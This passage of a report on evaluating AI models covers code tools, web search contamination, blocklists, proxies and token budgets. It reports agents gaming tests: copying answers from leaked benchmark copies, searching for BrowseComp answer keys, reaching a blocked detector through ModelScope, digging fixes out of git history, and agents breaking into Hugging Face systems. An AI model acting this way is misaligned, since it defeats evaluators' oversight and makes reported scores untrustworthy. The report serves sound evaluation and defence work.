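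No published study appears to compare plain Python with a full computer algebra system on research-level problems using current models. Snopov and Magai compared SageMath with no tools. The nearest comparison they cite, MathSensei (2024), measured the separate effects of Python and the Wolfram Alpha service, but on the much easier MATH benchmark.

The most frequent operation in the models' logs was finding a greatest common divisor, with 1,274 uses, and models listed combinations 1,041 times. Python's standard library can do both, so plain Python would probably have delivered a good part of the gain. Other calculations, such as the Alexander polynomials in the knot problem, would have taken much more work without SageMath.

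### The brute-force objection

xAI reported higher scores for its Grok 4 model on two high-school competitions, the AIME and the HMMT, when the model could use Python. In *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, which xAI commissioned, Epoch AI argues that readers should disregard these scores, because the authors of the problems expected people to solve them by hand.

Epoch AI's example comes from the 2025 AIME. The task is to count the ordered triples of positive integers (a, b, c), none larger than 3⁶, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷. No model had solved it in the test results that Epoch AI consulted. A short program does:

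```
from collections import Counter

cubes = [a**3 % 3**7 for a in range(1, 3**6 + 1)]
pairs = Counter((x + y) % 3**7 for x in cubes for y in cubes)
print(sum(pairs[-z % 3**7] for z in cubes))
```

The program adds about half a million pairs of cubes, looks up how many pairs each third cube completes, and prints 885735. Without code, a solver has to notice that a cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9. This means that either all three numbers are multiples of 3 or exactly one is, and the solver can count the two cases separately. The program doesn't need this argument, so a correct answer from a model with Python is poor evidence that the model can find it.

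Fatahi Bayat and colleagues looked for the same problem in written solutions. They use "tool-induced myopia" to mean that a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute, for example by checking many cases and treating the result as a proof. GPT-5 compared each model's solutions with and without Python, and on average it judged the tool-free solution to have fewer errors 52.4% of the time. Solutions with Python also omitted slightly more of the steps in the reference solution (48.8% against 46.2%). In a manual check of solutions that these measures had flagged as high-risk, about 55% showed signs of the problem.

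The average differences are small, but the judge preferred the solutions with Python for the two models whose accuracy improved most, o4-mini (narrowly) and Claude Opus 4 (58.6%). Among correct answers, the advantage of tool-free solutions generally grew with the number of tool calls, but harder problems may also prompt more calls. The study gives good reason to doubt that a correct answer reflects complete reasoning, but weaker evidence that Python makes the reasoning worse.

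Defenders of tools can reply that mathematicians use computers too. Snopov and Magai describe how researchers commonly compute examples, look for patterns and test conjectures, and they quote the mathematician V. I. Arnold's remark that "mathematics is the part of physics where experiments are cheap." Besiroglu and colleagues report that Terence Tao, a Fields medalist who reviewed some FrontierMath problems in 2024, expected that in the near term people without deep expertise in the field would need both AI and algebra packages to solve them. Withholding code creates an artificial handicap if an evaluator wants to know what a model could contribute to research. But when the aim is to find out whether the model can discover an argument, code can make the result meaningless, at least on problems like the one from the AIME.

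So it matters a lot whether the problems remain hard once a model can run code. FrontierMath's reviewers check that shortcuts generally can't replace understanding. Zhu and colleagues avoid answers such as 0, 1/2 or π, which turn up so often in physics that a model might guess them. They prefer large integers, precise decimals or complicated expressions. These rules make guessing harder, but an answer that is hard to guess can still be easy to compute. For example, the program above finds 885,735 almost immediately, though nobody would guess it.

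To resist brute force, a problem must also have too many cases to search. Changing the exponents in the AIME problem from 6 and 7 to 60 and 61 would make the argument by hand longer without changing its idea, but a program would have about 4 × 10²⁸ possible values to check for each number. A model could still solve smaller versions and look for a formula, as GPT-5.5 did with the knots. This takes more insight than counting every case, but the model can find the right formula without knowing why it is true.

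It is hard to tell how much of the measured gain comes from brute force. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* argues that code helps with more than algorithmic problems, since models also use it to explore problems that need abstract insight. Snopov and Magai found that their strongest models typically finished in three or four turns, which they interpret as a sign that these models used SageMath mainly to check answers. The models that used it most, the DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.7, scored in the lower half. However, a low number of calls doesn't rule out brute force, because a single call can contain an entire search, as in the AIME program.

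A test can avoid the problem by requiring a proof. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model achieved a gold-medal-level result on the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without tools or internet access, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. These proofs are harder to grade than numbers, and Epoch AI warns that companies grading their own models may use different standards for partial credit.

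An evaluator can require proofs and still let models use tools. IMProofBench (2025) requires proofs for 39 research-level problems and gives models Python, SageMath, a command line and web search. The best model, GPT-5, produced fully correct proofs for 22% of the problems.

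## What does web search add, and how can it spoil a test?

Web search lets a model find facts and papers that it did not learn in training or cannot recall. This can raise a score by more than 10 percentage points on questions that depend on such knowledge. Search can also lead the model to a published copy of the test, and a scorer that sees only the final answer can't distinguish a copied answer from one the model worked out.

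### How a search tool works

A harness usually provides web search as two separate operations, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, call "search" and "visit". The model first sends a query and receives a ranked list of web addresses, each with a short excerpt from the page. It then chooses which pages to open. If the evaluator has a blocklist, meaning a list of forbidden sites, the two tools work roughly like this:

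```
search(query):
    results = search_engine(query)
    drop results whose address is on the blocklist
    return address and excerpt for the top results

visit(address):
    if address is on the blocklist:
        return "blocked"
    text = extract_text(download(address))
    return text up to the page limit, with a notice if cut
```

Both tools need the blocklist because an excerpt in the result list can contain an answer even if the model never opens the page.

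Text extraction converts a web page into text the model can process, but it may lose formulas, tables or content the page loads separately. Some tools return only a summary of the relevant passages, so details left out of the summary never reach the model.

The page limit keeps one long document from filling the context window. A notice that the text is incomplete should prevent misunderstandings, but models can ignore it. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to classify about 2.6 million items in a file. The reading tool returned 49 lines, with instructions for continuing. The model treated these as the whole file, submitted 49 answers and ended the run. A search tool that shortens long pages could cause the same mistake.

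An evaluator can build these tools around a search engine or use the search function that a model's developer provides. The built-in function takes less work but may offer little control. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a study from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) mainly used Perplexity's agents because its interface let them allow or block sites and filter pages by date. The interfaces for Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models had too few filters for the same experiments.

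### Tests of search and tests that allow it

Some benchmarks measure how well a model searches. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require a model to navigate the web, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, combines web browsing with other tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and FrontierMath, search is optional and supplements the model's knowledge and reasoning.

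When a model can search, its score on one of these benchmarks is hard to interpret, because the model can do well by knowing the answer, finding it or reasoning it out. Han and colleagues recommend that evaluators of search agents prioritize benchmarks such as BrowseComp. They point out that conventional benchmarks don't measure how well an agent searches, and that models can answer many of their questions from memory.

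Memory can affect BrowseComp too. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study in which Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM 5.1 solved many BrowseComp questions after very few searches. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents were checking answers they had already memorized. They built LiveBrowseComp, whose 335 questions depend on facts published in the 90 days before its construction.

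According to OpenTrain AI, which reproduces the paper's abstract, every agent scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp without search. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Some of this drop may come from harder questions, because the researchers excluded globally prominent events and obscure facts are harder to find. But models' rankings on older tests also no longer reliably predicted their rankings on LiveBrowseComp, which would be surprising if the new questions were simply harder for every model.

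### How much search adds

Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 17 points higher, but these gains can't be attributed to search alone. In its run with tools, Mythos Preview also had a code tool and could use up to 3 million tokens, with compaction every 50,000 tokens, according to the summary *Humanity's Last Exam*.

Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same agent with search on and off. They tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, where some of the researchers work, on five sets of medical questions and 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's counts, gives the share of questions for which the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer.

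| Benchmark | Questions | Search off | Search on | Answer found online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, subset | 149 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |

MedXpertQA is the best evidence that search can help legitimately. The agent gained 12 points there, although it found the published answer to fewer than 1% of the questions. MedMCQA had the largest gain, but the agent also found answers to almost a quarter of its questions. The study's subgroup results imply a score of about 85% on the other questions, still far above the 72.5% without search. If those questions were about as difficult as the full set, the detected leaks probably explain only a small part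 of the gain.

The benefit also depends on what the questions require. In Han and colleagues' experiments, search roughly tripled the score of Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. It more than doubled the score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but made almost no difference on GPQA. On Zhu and colleagues' unpublished physics problems, search added only 2 points to the score of GPT-5 with Python.

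Web search might help models with research mathematics because a problem can depend on a little-known theorem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an October 2025 test of GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy on the 48 private problems that the tier then had. Outside evaluators could not yet run these models through their own software, so Epoch AI entered the problems into the developers' web apps with a simple prompt and graded the answers by hand. The apps gave the models web search and code execution.

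GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in the web app, one more than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. When OpenAI made GPT-5 Pro available to developers, Epoch AI also ran it on the usual scaffold, which provides Python but no search. It again solved six problems, four of them the same as before, for a total of eight across the two runs.

This is weak evidence that search doesn't help. The web app differed from Epoch AI's scaffold in its prompt and code environment, and probably in how long it let the model work, so these differences could have canceled out a benefit from search. Each setting also had only one run, and the comparison depends on four problems. A model often solves a somewhat different set of problems across identical runs, so search could have helped with several problems without changing the totals.

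### How the answers leak

Epoch AI considers web search valid on FrontierMath because the problems aren't public and looking up mathematical papers is allowed. Many other benchmarks are public, and researchers often share them through Hugging Face, a platform for datasets and models. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA restrict access to their official copies there, but users have re-uploaded the questions without restrictions. An agent that searches for the wording of a question may find one of these copies.

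Han and colleagues call this search-time contamination, by analogy with the older problem of test questions appearing in a model's training data. In one of their examples, Sonar Deep Research had already answered a question from Humanity's Last Exam when it found a copy of the benchmark. It compared the two answers and submitted the one from the copy, so it got credit for a question it had answered incorrectly on its own.

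The study tested three Perplexity agents in May and June 2025. The agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0–1.2% in SimpleQA and 1.9–4.2% in GPQA. These questions might have been easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by approximately 15%. If that means percentage points, the copies added about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. That is small, but Han and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 beat its o4-mini by only 2.2 points on that benchmark.

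The true effect for these agents is probably larger, because the detection program recognized only Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name. It would have missed a copy on a personal blog, for example. The rates don't apply to other agents. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews. Whether a public benchmark leaks can therefore depend on the search tool.

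Han and colleagues also restricted search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, which suggests that later pages contained some of the answers. This test is less conclusive than blocking Hugging Face, because newer pages can also contain legitimate information. The date filter was also imperfect, because some pages have no recorded date.

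Wang and colleagues looked for leaks across the wider web, including forums and exam-preparation sites. They separated search results that only point to a benchmark or exam site from pages that contain the question's wording but no answer, and from pages that contain both. A language model judged whether each page revealed the answer. When checked against human labels on Medbullets, it found 83% of the true leaks and raised no false alarms.

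Only pages that contained the answer consistently helped the agent. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was correct 19% of the time before it opened such a page and 79% afterward. After opening the page, it sometimes chose the wrong option because the page listed the options in a different order, then corrected itself a turn or two later. Search results that only pointed to a benchmark site were usually associated with slower progress toward the right answer, perhaps because hard questions led to longer searches. Counting visits to suspicious sites can therefore overstate how much those visits raised a score.

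Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate performance on questions from Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. This matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no search result pointed to a benchmark site (20.8%). However, the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, and three extra correct answers would raise the score by just 2 points. Unless the detector missed several leaks, part of the 4-point difference is probably due to the two groups of questions differing in difficulty.

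Frequent leaks can also have little effect on a score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could hardly have raised its score. But for those 60 questions, the result with search is still useless as evidence of reasoning.

Models may also look for a benchmark's answers deliberately. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores after an improved detection system flagged "unintended solutions" that an earlier version had missed. The correction notice links to a post on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is taking a test. A model that recognizes the benchmark can search for its answer key by name.

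The system flagged 11 problems in a run that used several cooperating agents. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still solved eight. The score fell only slightly, from 86.8% to 86.6%. This suggests that the model could have solved most of the flagged problems without the leaks, although the original run could not have shown that.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

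The most reliable protection is to use questions whose answers aren't on the web. Nearly all FrontierMath problems are private, and Epoch AI can give models web search on its Open Problems benchmark because nobody has published a solution. However, outsiders can't check private questions for errors or run the test themselves. Private questions can also leak when they're used. An agent may put part of one into a search query, and Han and colleagues warn that evaluators can spread benchmark questions when they share their search logs.

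Two common precautions, access restrictions and canary strings, do little against search. Access restrictions protect only the official copy. A canary string is a distinctive piece of text that helps developers recognize test data and leave it out of training, but it doesn't prevent an agent from opening a page. Han and colleagues also found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA with the string removed.

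Evaluators commonly block known sources of answers to public benchmarks. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, it used a blocklist for both searching and fetching, and published the exact list, which lets other evaluators use the same restrictions. Epoch AI warns that evaluators must keep updating a blocklist because the web is so large and other sites may host parts of a problem. Blocking an entire site such as GitHub also removes useful documentation along with the answers.

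A blocklist inside the search tool isn't enough if the model also has a command line with internet access, because it can download pages without using the search tool. The harness then needs a proxy, a program that relays all traffic between the sandbox and the internet. The proxy can block forbidden addresses and record every request. It works only if the sandbox has no other route to the internet, since programs can bypass proxy settings.

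Sonthalia and colleagues used a blocking proxy in a benchmark where agents had to process millions of items on a limited budget. One task was to estimate whether each of 5.6 million documents came from a person or a language model. The agents needed internet access to install packages and download small models. The proxy blocked pages containing the correct labels, as well as models trained on those labels. It returned a message that the resource was prohibited and the agent should not try to get around the block.

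Since the blocklist might have gaps, a language model also reviewed all 60 main runs, including the agents' reasoning, tool calls and web requests. It judged 59 runs clean. In the other, GLM 5.3 Flash knowingly downloaded a detector trained partly on the test's data. The proxy blocked Hugging Face, but the agent found the detector on ModelScope, another site that hosts models, which the proxy did not block. Sonthalia and colleagues added the missing source to the blocklist and replaced the run. The count of 59 clean runs depends on the accuracy of the model that reviewed them.

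In software benchmarks, the answer may already be inside the sandbox. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks based on existing software projects. Git, which many programmers use to track changes, stores a project's history, and that history can include the fix the model is supposed to write. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, reports that agents used git commands to find existing fixes and also looked for corrected versions of the code online.

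CAIS moved the original history to a hidden location and gave the agent a new one with a single entry. The harness restores the original only when it checks the solution. CAIS also blocked five GitHub addresses from which agents could download the corrected code. It does not report how much the exploits had raised scores, and it warns that stronger models may find other ways around the fixes. The fixes have two clear weaknesses, since the old history remains somewhere in the sandbox while the agent works, and sites other than GitHub may host the same code. Evaluators who use the benchmark's official software images may not have the fixes.

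Cutting off the internet completely would close the online routes, and agents can still search if the harness contains an offline collection of pages. Wang and colleagues recommend an isolated collection that every agent shares, so that agents differ only in their model or reasoning method. A fixed collection also makes a test easier to repeat, because live pages and search rankings change. But such a test may not show how well an agent copes with unreliable pages and missing information on the open web.

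Isolation also protects outsiders. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into real systems at Hugging Face. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites both OpenAI's account of the incident and an independent investigation.

An offline collection can still contain the answers if the evaluator chooses it badly. Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent that appears to rely on restricted sources such as the medical database PubMed, never visited a page containing the answer on 100 MedQA questions. But its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. The evaluator therefore has to check the collection against each benchmark.

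Someone still has to check what the agents did, whatever the harness blocks. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript, then checked the flagged ones by hand and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. A better detection system later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Reviewers of commercial agents often get only a final report and a list of sources, without the full trajectory that would show whether an agent had reached its answer before it found the leaked one.

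Han and colleagues recommend that developers of open agents publish complete trajectories so that others can look for leaks. But a published trajectory contains the question and often the answer, and a later agent may find it through search. Han and colleagues redacted the reasoning and answer in their main example for this reason. Evaluators could instead give outside reviewers restricted access to the logs, though the copies on Hugging Face show how easily restricted material can become public.

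## How are token budgets counted and enforced?

A harness needs a rule for ending runs because a model may never stop by itself. *Setting Limits*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) Inspect documentation, gives two common cases. A model can get stuck on a task it can't realistically complete, or start a command that hangs forever. Limits also control costs. In cybersecurity tests with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, AISI spent about $10 on the average run and less than $60 on the most expensive one.

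Limits also help make scores comparable, since a model that can work ten times as long as another has an advantage. But the same limit can allow two models different amounts of work, depending on what the harness counts.

### What each limit penalizes

Inspect lets an evaluator combine several limits on one task:

| Limit | What Inspect counts | What uses it up quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | Input and output of every call | Many turns, long tool results |
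| Output tokens | Everything the model writes, including its reasoning | Long reasoning |
| Weighted tokens | A formula, such as (input × 0.1) + output | Depends on the weights |
| Turns | Calls to the model | Working in small steps |
| Messages | Instructions, replies and tool results in the conversation | Many tool calls, even within one turn |
| Clock time | All the time that passes | Slow models, slow code, busy servers |
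| Working time | Clock time minus waiting | Slow models, slow code |
| Money | Tokens multiplied by their prices | Expensive models |

A turn limit favors models that make several tool calls per turn, while a message limit removes most of that advantage. Suppose a conversation starts with two messages and is limited to 30. A model that makes one tool call per turn adds two messages each time, its own reply and the result, so it gets 14 turns. A model that makes four calls per turn adds five messages each time, so it gets only five full turns.

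With a clock limit, the same model can score lower on a day when the provider's servers are busy. A working-time limit avoids this by leaving out time spent waiting for a connection or retrying a failed request. However, it can miss work that continues in the background during a wait, so AISI recommends setting a clock limit as well. Its example allows 10 minutes of working time and 30 minutes on the clock. Individual commands can also have shorter timeouts, so that one bad command doesn't use up the whole run.

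Researchers sometimes set separate budgets for different resources. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) gives an agent one budget for tool calls and another for output tokens. Only successful tool calls count toward the first budget, but the tokens an agent writes to make a failed call still count toward the second.

### Why total tokens grow faster than the conversation

The harness resends the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds a tokens, the first turn uses about a tokens, the second 2a, the third 3a and so on. After T turns, the total is about

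a + 2a + … + Ta = aT(T + 1)/2.

The conversation grows in proportion to T, but the total grows roughly with its square. With a = 5,000:

| Turn | Length of the conversation | Total tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 275,000 |
| 16 | 80,000 | 680,000 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 1,050,000 |

At this rate, a budget of 100,000 tokens allows five full turns and a budget of 1,000,000 tokens allows 19, so ten times as many tokens allow less than four times as many turns.

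FrontierMath's token limit probably counts resent text again at every call, although Epoch AI doesn't state this in its prompt. The benchmark runs on Inspect, whose default token limit covers all tokens in every call. If Epoch AI's limit works the same way, a model that adds 5,000 tokens per turn passes the threshold for forced submission in turn 16, when its conversation is only about 80,000 tokens long.

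The simple sum leaves out the instructions and tool descriptions, which the harness also resends. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) includes them as a fixed prefix of F tokens. If the history grows by h tokens per turn, the total input over R turns is

X = RF + R(R − 1)h/2.

When F is large and the run is short, the first term dominates, and taking 1% more turns uses about 1% more input tokens. In a long run, the second term dominates and the increase approaches 2%. A harness with dozens of detailed tool descriptions can therefore use up much of a small budget before the history adds many tokens.

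Measurements from real runs fit this pattern. *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can work out where they are by moving through a series of images. On one of its tasks, the median input for Gemini 3 Flash rose from about 1,100 tokens at the first step to 32,600 at the 40th. If the input rose steadily between those values, it would total about 674,000 tokens, close to the 649,000 that the median run used.

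Most of the text an agent processes at each step is repeated from earlier steps. *TokTier* (2026) reports that the median step in TraceLab, a collection of recorded agent runs, contained 126,180 tokens of earlier text and only 857 new ones. *The Harness Effect* (2026) cites ratios of about 100 input tokens per output token in commercial agents. At that ratio, a limit on output tokens doesn't count about 99% of the tokens in a run.

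### How the counting rule changes the result

Providers charge less for input that repeats the beginning of an earlier prompt, because they can cache (store) their processing of that text and reuse it. *The Harness Effect* puts the price of cached input at roughly a tenth of the normal rate. An evaluator who wants the token budget to reflect real costs can give cached tokens a lower weight.

In their benchmark of large, repetitive workloads, Sonthalia and colleagues gave each run a budget of 10 hours and 5 million weighted tokens. Each new input token counted as 1, each cached input token as 1/10, and each output token as 2.

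The choice of token weights can reverse a comparison between two models. In this invented example, run A has many short turns, with 900,000 input tokens (800,000 of them cached) and 100,000 output tokens. Run B has fewer turns and longer reasoning, with 300,000 input tokens (200,000 cached) and 300,000 output tokens.

| Counting rule | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Input plus output | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
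| Output only | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| One tenth of input, plus output | 190,000 | 330,000 |
| Sonthalia and colleagues' weights | 380,000 | 720,000 |

Run A used more tokens than run B under the first rule and fewer under the other three. With a limit of 500,000 tokens, counting everything would cut both runs short, while Sonthalia and colleagues' weights would stop only run B. A reported budget of "1 million tokens" is therefore incomplete without the counting rule.

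A limit in dollars also depends on the provider's prices. AISI's documentation includes example prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. At those prices, run A would cost about $1.33 with Sonnet 5.5 and 7 cents with Luna. A $2 limit would therefore let Sonnet 5.5 do about 1.5 times as much work as in run A, and Luna nearly 30 times as much. That is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know what $2 can buy, but not if they want to compare the two models after the same amount of work.

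The harness must also count tokens from any other models that help the agent. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, studied web agents with modules that use a language model to extract lessons from earlier tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash on the WebArena benchmark, these agents took at most 10 steps per task and used between 83,000 and 107,000 tokens on average. An agent without these modules could take 15 steps but used only 74,000, partly because the harness removed duplicated text from the web pages it read. Giving every agent the same 10-step limit would have let those with modules use more computation.

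Hajimiri and colleagues recommend reporting total token use across all modules. Their 15-step limit matches token budgets only approximately, because agents choose their own actions and some tasks take more tokens than others. In a few tasks, the plain agent used slightly more tokens than an agent with modules.

Some published token counts leave out part of the system. *GeoGuesser Bench* tested a design in which one model plans, a smaller one acts and another component compresses the history, but it counted only the planner's tokens. Inspect also excludes some calls, those to a model that monitors the agent or approves its actions, but this is justified because they serve the evaluator and don't help solve the task.

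### Budget, context window and reply limit

A token budget covers the whole run, while the context window and any limit the evaluator sets on reply length (`max_tokens` in Inspect) apply to each call. In the earlier example, the run used more than 1 million tokens over 20 turns, but no call involved more than 100,000, so each would have fit in a context window of 128,000 tokens.

A run can also fill the context window long before it uses up the budget. If each turn adds 50,000 tokens, perhaps because the model opens long documents, the conversation reaches 200,000 tokens in the fourth turn, when the run has used only 500,000 tokens of its budget. A larger budget would not help a model with a 200,000-token window unless the harness shortened the conversation.

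A limit on the length of each reply can stop a single reply from using a large part of the token budget, but it can also cut off useful reasoning. Epoch AI normally sets no such limit. However, when it tested Grok 4 on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, it followed xAI's advice and capped the output of each request at 128,000 tokens.

Providers may also impose their own limits. In the main evaluation of *GeoGuesser Bench*, 93 runs ended because a request exceeded the provider's size limit, 69 with Claude models and 24 with GLM-5V-Turbo. A reader who saw only the scores could mistake the effect of these limits for poor place recognition.

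### Truncation and compaction

By default, Inspect's standard agent stops when the conversation fills the context window. The evaluator can instead turn on truncation, which removes old messages so the run can continue. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the automatic setting shortens the conversation by roughly 30%.

Truncation is simple, but the model loses whatever the old messages contained. If it ruled out an approach early in the run, it may try it again. Truncation can also prevent a run from ever reaching its message limit, because removing old messages lowers the count. AISI suggests a time or token limit for such runs.

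Compaction can preserve more of the history. Inspect can edit the conversation, for example by keeping only the three most recent tool uses, or replace older messages with a summary. Editing clears the model's older reasoning along with old tool results, so an exact number that a program printed earlier may disappear. A summary can preserve that number if the model writing it treats it as important, but it can also omit a condition or state a guess as fact. Each later summary builds on the previous one, so such a mistake can persist for the rest of the run.

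This loss would be especially harmful with a stateless Python tool like FrontierMath's, because the model's earlier code survives only in the conversation. If compaction removes a long function, the model has to write it again. A harness that lets the model save files would avoid this problem, provided that the compacted context still shows that the files exist.

Inspect keeps the original messages after compaction and changes only what it sends to the model, so a reviewer can still read the full history. The UK AI Security Institute warns that Inspect doesn't check whether a forced compaction shortened the input. If the next call also overflows, the harness should truncate the conversation or stop instead of compacting again.

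Keeping the context short also makes a budget last longer. If the context stays the same size, total tokens grow in proportion to the number of turns. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives an example in which each turn adds 500 tokens. Resending the full history uses about 6 times as many tokens over 100 turns as holding the context at 4,000 tokens, and about 13 times as many over 200 turns. In the earlier example with 5,000 tokens per turn, limiting each call to 20,000 tokens would make a million-token budget last about 51 turns instead of 19, not counting the tokens used for compaction.

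The cost of compaction depends on the method and on how tokens are counted. Writing a summary takes an extra model call, which Inspect can exclude from both turn and token limits. Changing an old message also means that the next prompt no longer matches the previous one from that point on, so the provider charges full price for everything after the change. Frequent compaction could therefore reduce a simple token total by much more than it reduces the bill.

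### What happens at the limit

A hard limit ends the run, while a soft limit warns the model or restricts what it can do next. FrontierMath's soft limit, for example, forces a submission before the hard limit. The harness in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) sends a budget update each time the model uses another 10% of its tokens. At 90%, it sends "FINISH NOW". If the model still doesn't finish, the harness submits the latest output, even though the model might have chosen an earlier one.

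When a run reaches a limit, Inspect stops it and scores whatever output exists, rather than treating the limit as a technical error. AISI says this output is nearly always incorrect. The main agent may also have delegated part of the task to another agent with its own limit. If that second agent works as a tool and runs out of tokens, Inspect reports this to the main agent and lets it continue.

When a task has many separate answers, a harness can give partial credit. Sonthalia and colleagues' agents had to write millions of predictions to a file. After the run, the harness filled any gaps with uninformative answers, such as a random category or a confidence of 0.5. An agent that delivered nothing therefore scored about the same as one that guessed, while one that had saved a rough version early kept the credit for it.

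Sonthalia and colleagues found that 21 of their 60 runs ended because the agent had used up its tokens, and eight of those 21 had not delivered the required file. They then repeated all 21 runs with the same stated budget but without stopping agents that exceeded it. Some scores rose sharply, including Claude Opus 5's score for detecting AI-written text, while others remained poor.

### Telling the model how much is left

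A model can account for its remaining tokens only if the harness supplies the number or lets the model calculate it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) introduces a Budget Tracker that adds each tool's used and remaining budget to every round of the conversation. The tracker also gives brief advice at the start on how to use the tools at different budget levels. The hypothesis is that models can adapt to this information without further training.

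How the budget is presented to the model may affect its performance. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares an explicit budget, which gives the number of tool calls left, with an implicit one, in which the model has $10,000 for 500 questions and sees the price of a call and the number of calls it has made. If a call costs $50 and the model has made 80, it must work out that it can afford 120 more. A model that handles the explicit version but not the implicit one may be bad at tracking the budget, even if it is good at deciding when a tool is worth using.

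Other harnesses do some of the planning for the model. The one in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) displays the remaining tool calls and output tokens, then instructs the model either to search or to answer in the current turn. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a separate checker predicts how much of the budget the agent's plan would use and requests a new plan if it would exceed the limit. In one example, a tool uses 38 units per call but has only a 35% chance of success, so getting a result takes about 109 units on average. The checker doesn't show the agent predicted tool results, because they could reveal the answer.

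These designs help the model to different degrees. A budget display gives it information, while a checker that predicts success rates makes part of the decision for it. If a score improves after an evaluator adds such a checker, the system as a whole performs better, but the model itself may not be planning better.

Agents can exhaust their token budget even when they can monitor it. Sonthalia and colleagues' agents could check their remaining time and tokens at any point, and were told that the harness would stop them at either limit. Eight runs still ran out of tokens without delivering the file, four of them by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of these, a summary of the model's reasoning included the phrase "keeping an eye on the budget". It then started a script that made thousands of calls to the model, and the budget ran out soon afterward. A warning between turns can't help much when one action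 can use most of the budget.

Agents can also stop too early. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mistook 49 lines for the whole file, it had nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left. Claude Sonnet 5 ended another run after using only 1 million tokens and scored 0.113, compared with 0.444 when it answered the same task's questions one at a time. A larger budget would not have helped in either case, because each agent ended its run before running out of tokens.

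In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured budget awareness separately from task success. At each step, an agent had to predict upper and lower bounds for the budget it still needed, and warn if it was unlikely to finish. Across five leading agents and four environments, the correlation between an agent's strength and its budget awareness was only about 0.35. That estimate is imprecise with so few agents, but it suggests that a strong agent can still be poor at judging how much work remains.

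Lin and colleagues also found that training can improve budget awareness. This training might raise a model's score on a benchmark with a tight budget by helping it submit answers in time, without making it better at the mathematics.

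## How much do scores rise when the budget rises?

Raising the token budget well above its usual level adds about 12 percentage points to the average score on FrontierMath and on Humanity's Last Exam, but almost nothing on some other benchmarks. These figures come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at AISI tested models on seven benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens. They argue that a low score at a single small budget may show only that the model ran out of tokens.

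### How the study worked

The main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Stronger models now exist, but three generations from each of two developers allow a comparison over time. McFadyen and colleagues also reused data from two AISI cybersecurity tests, which brought the number of models to 12.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Token limit per run |
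|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Complete technical work at a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Change existing software | 100 | 30 million |
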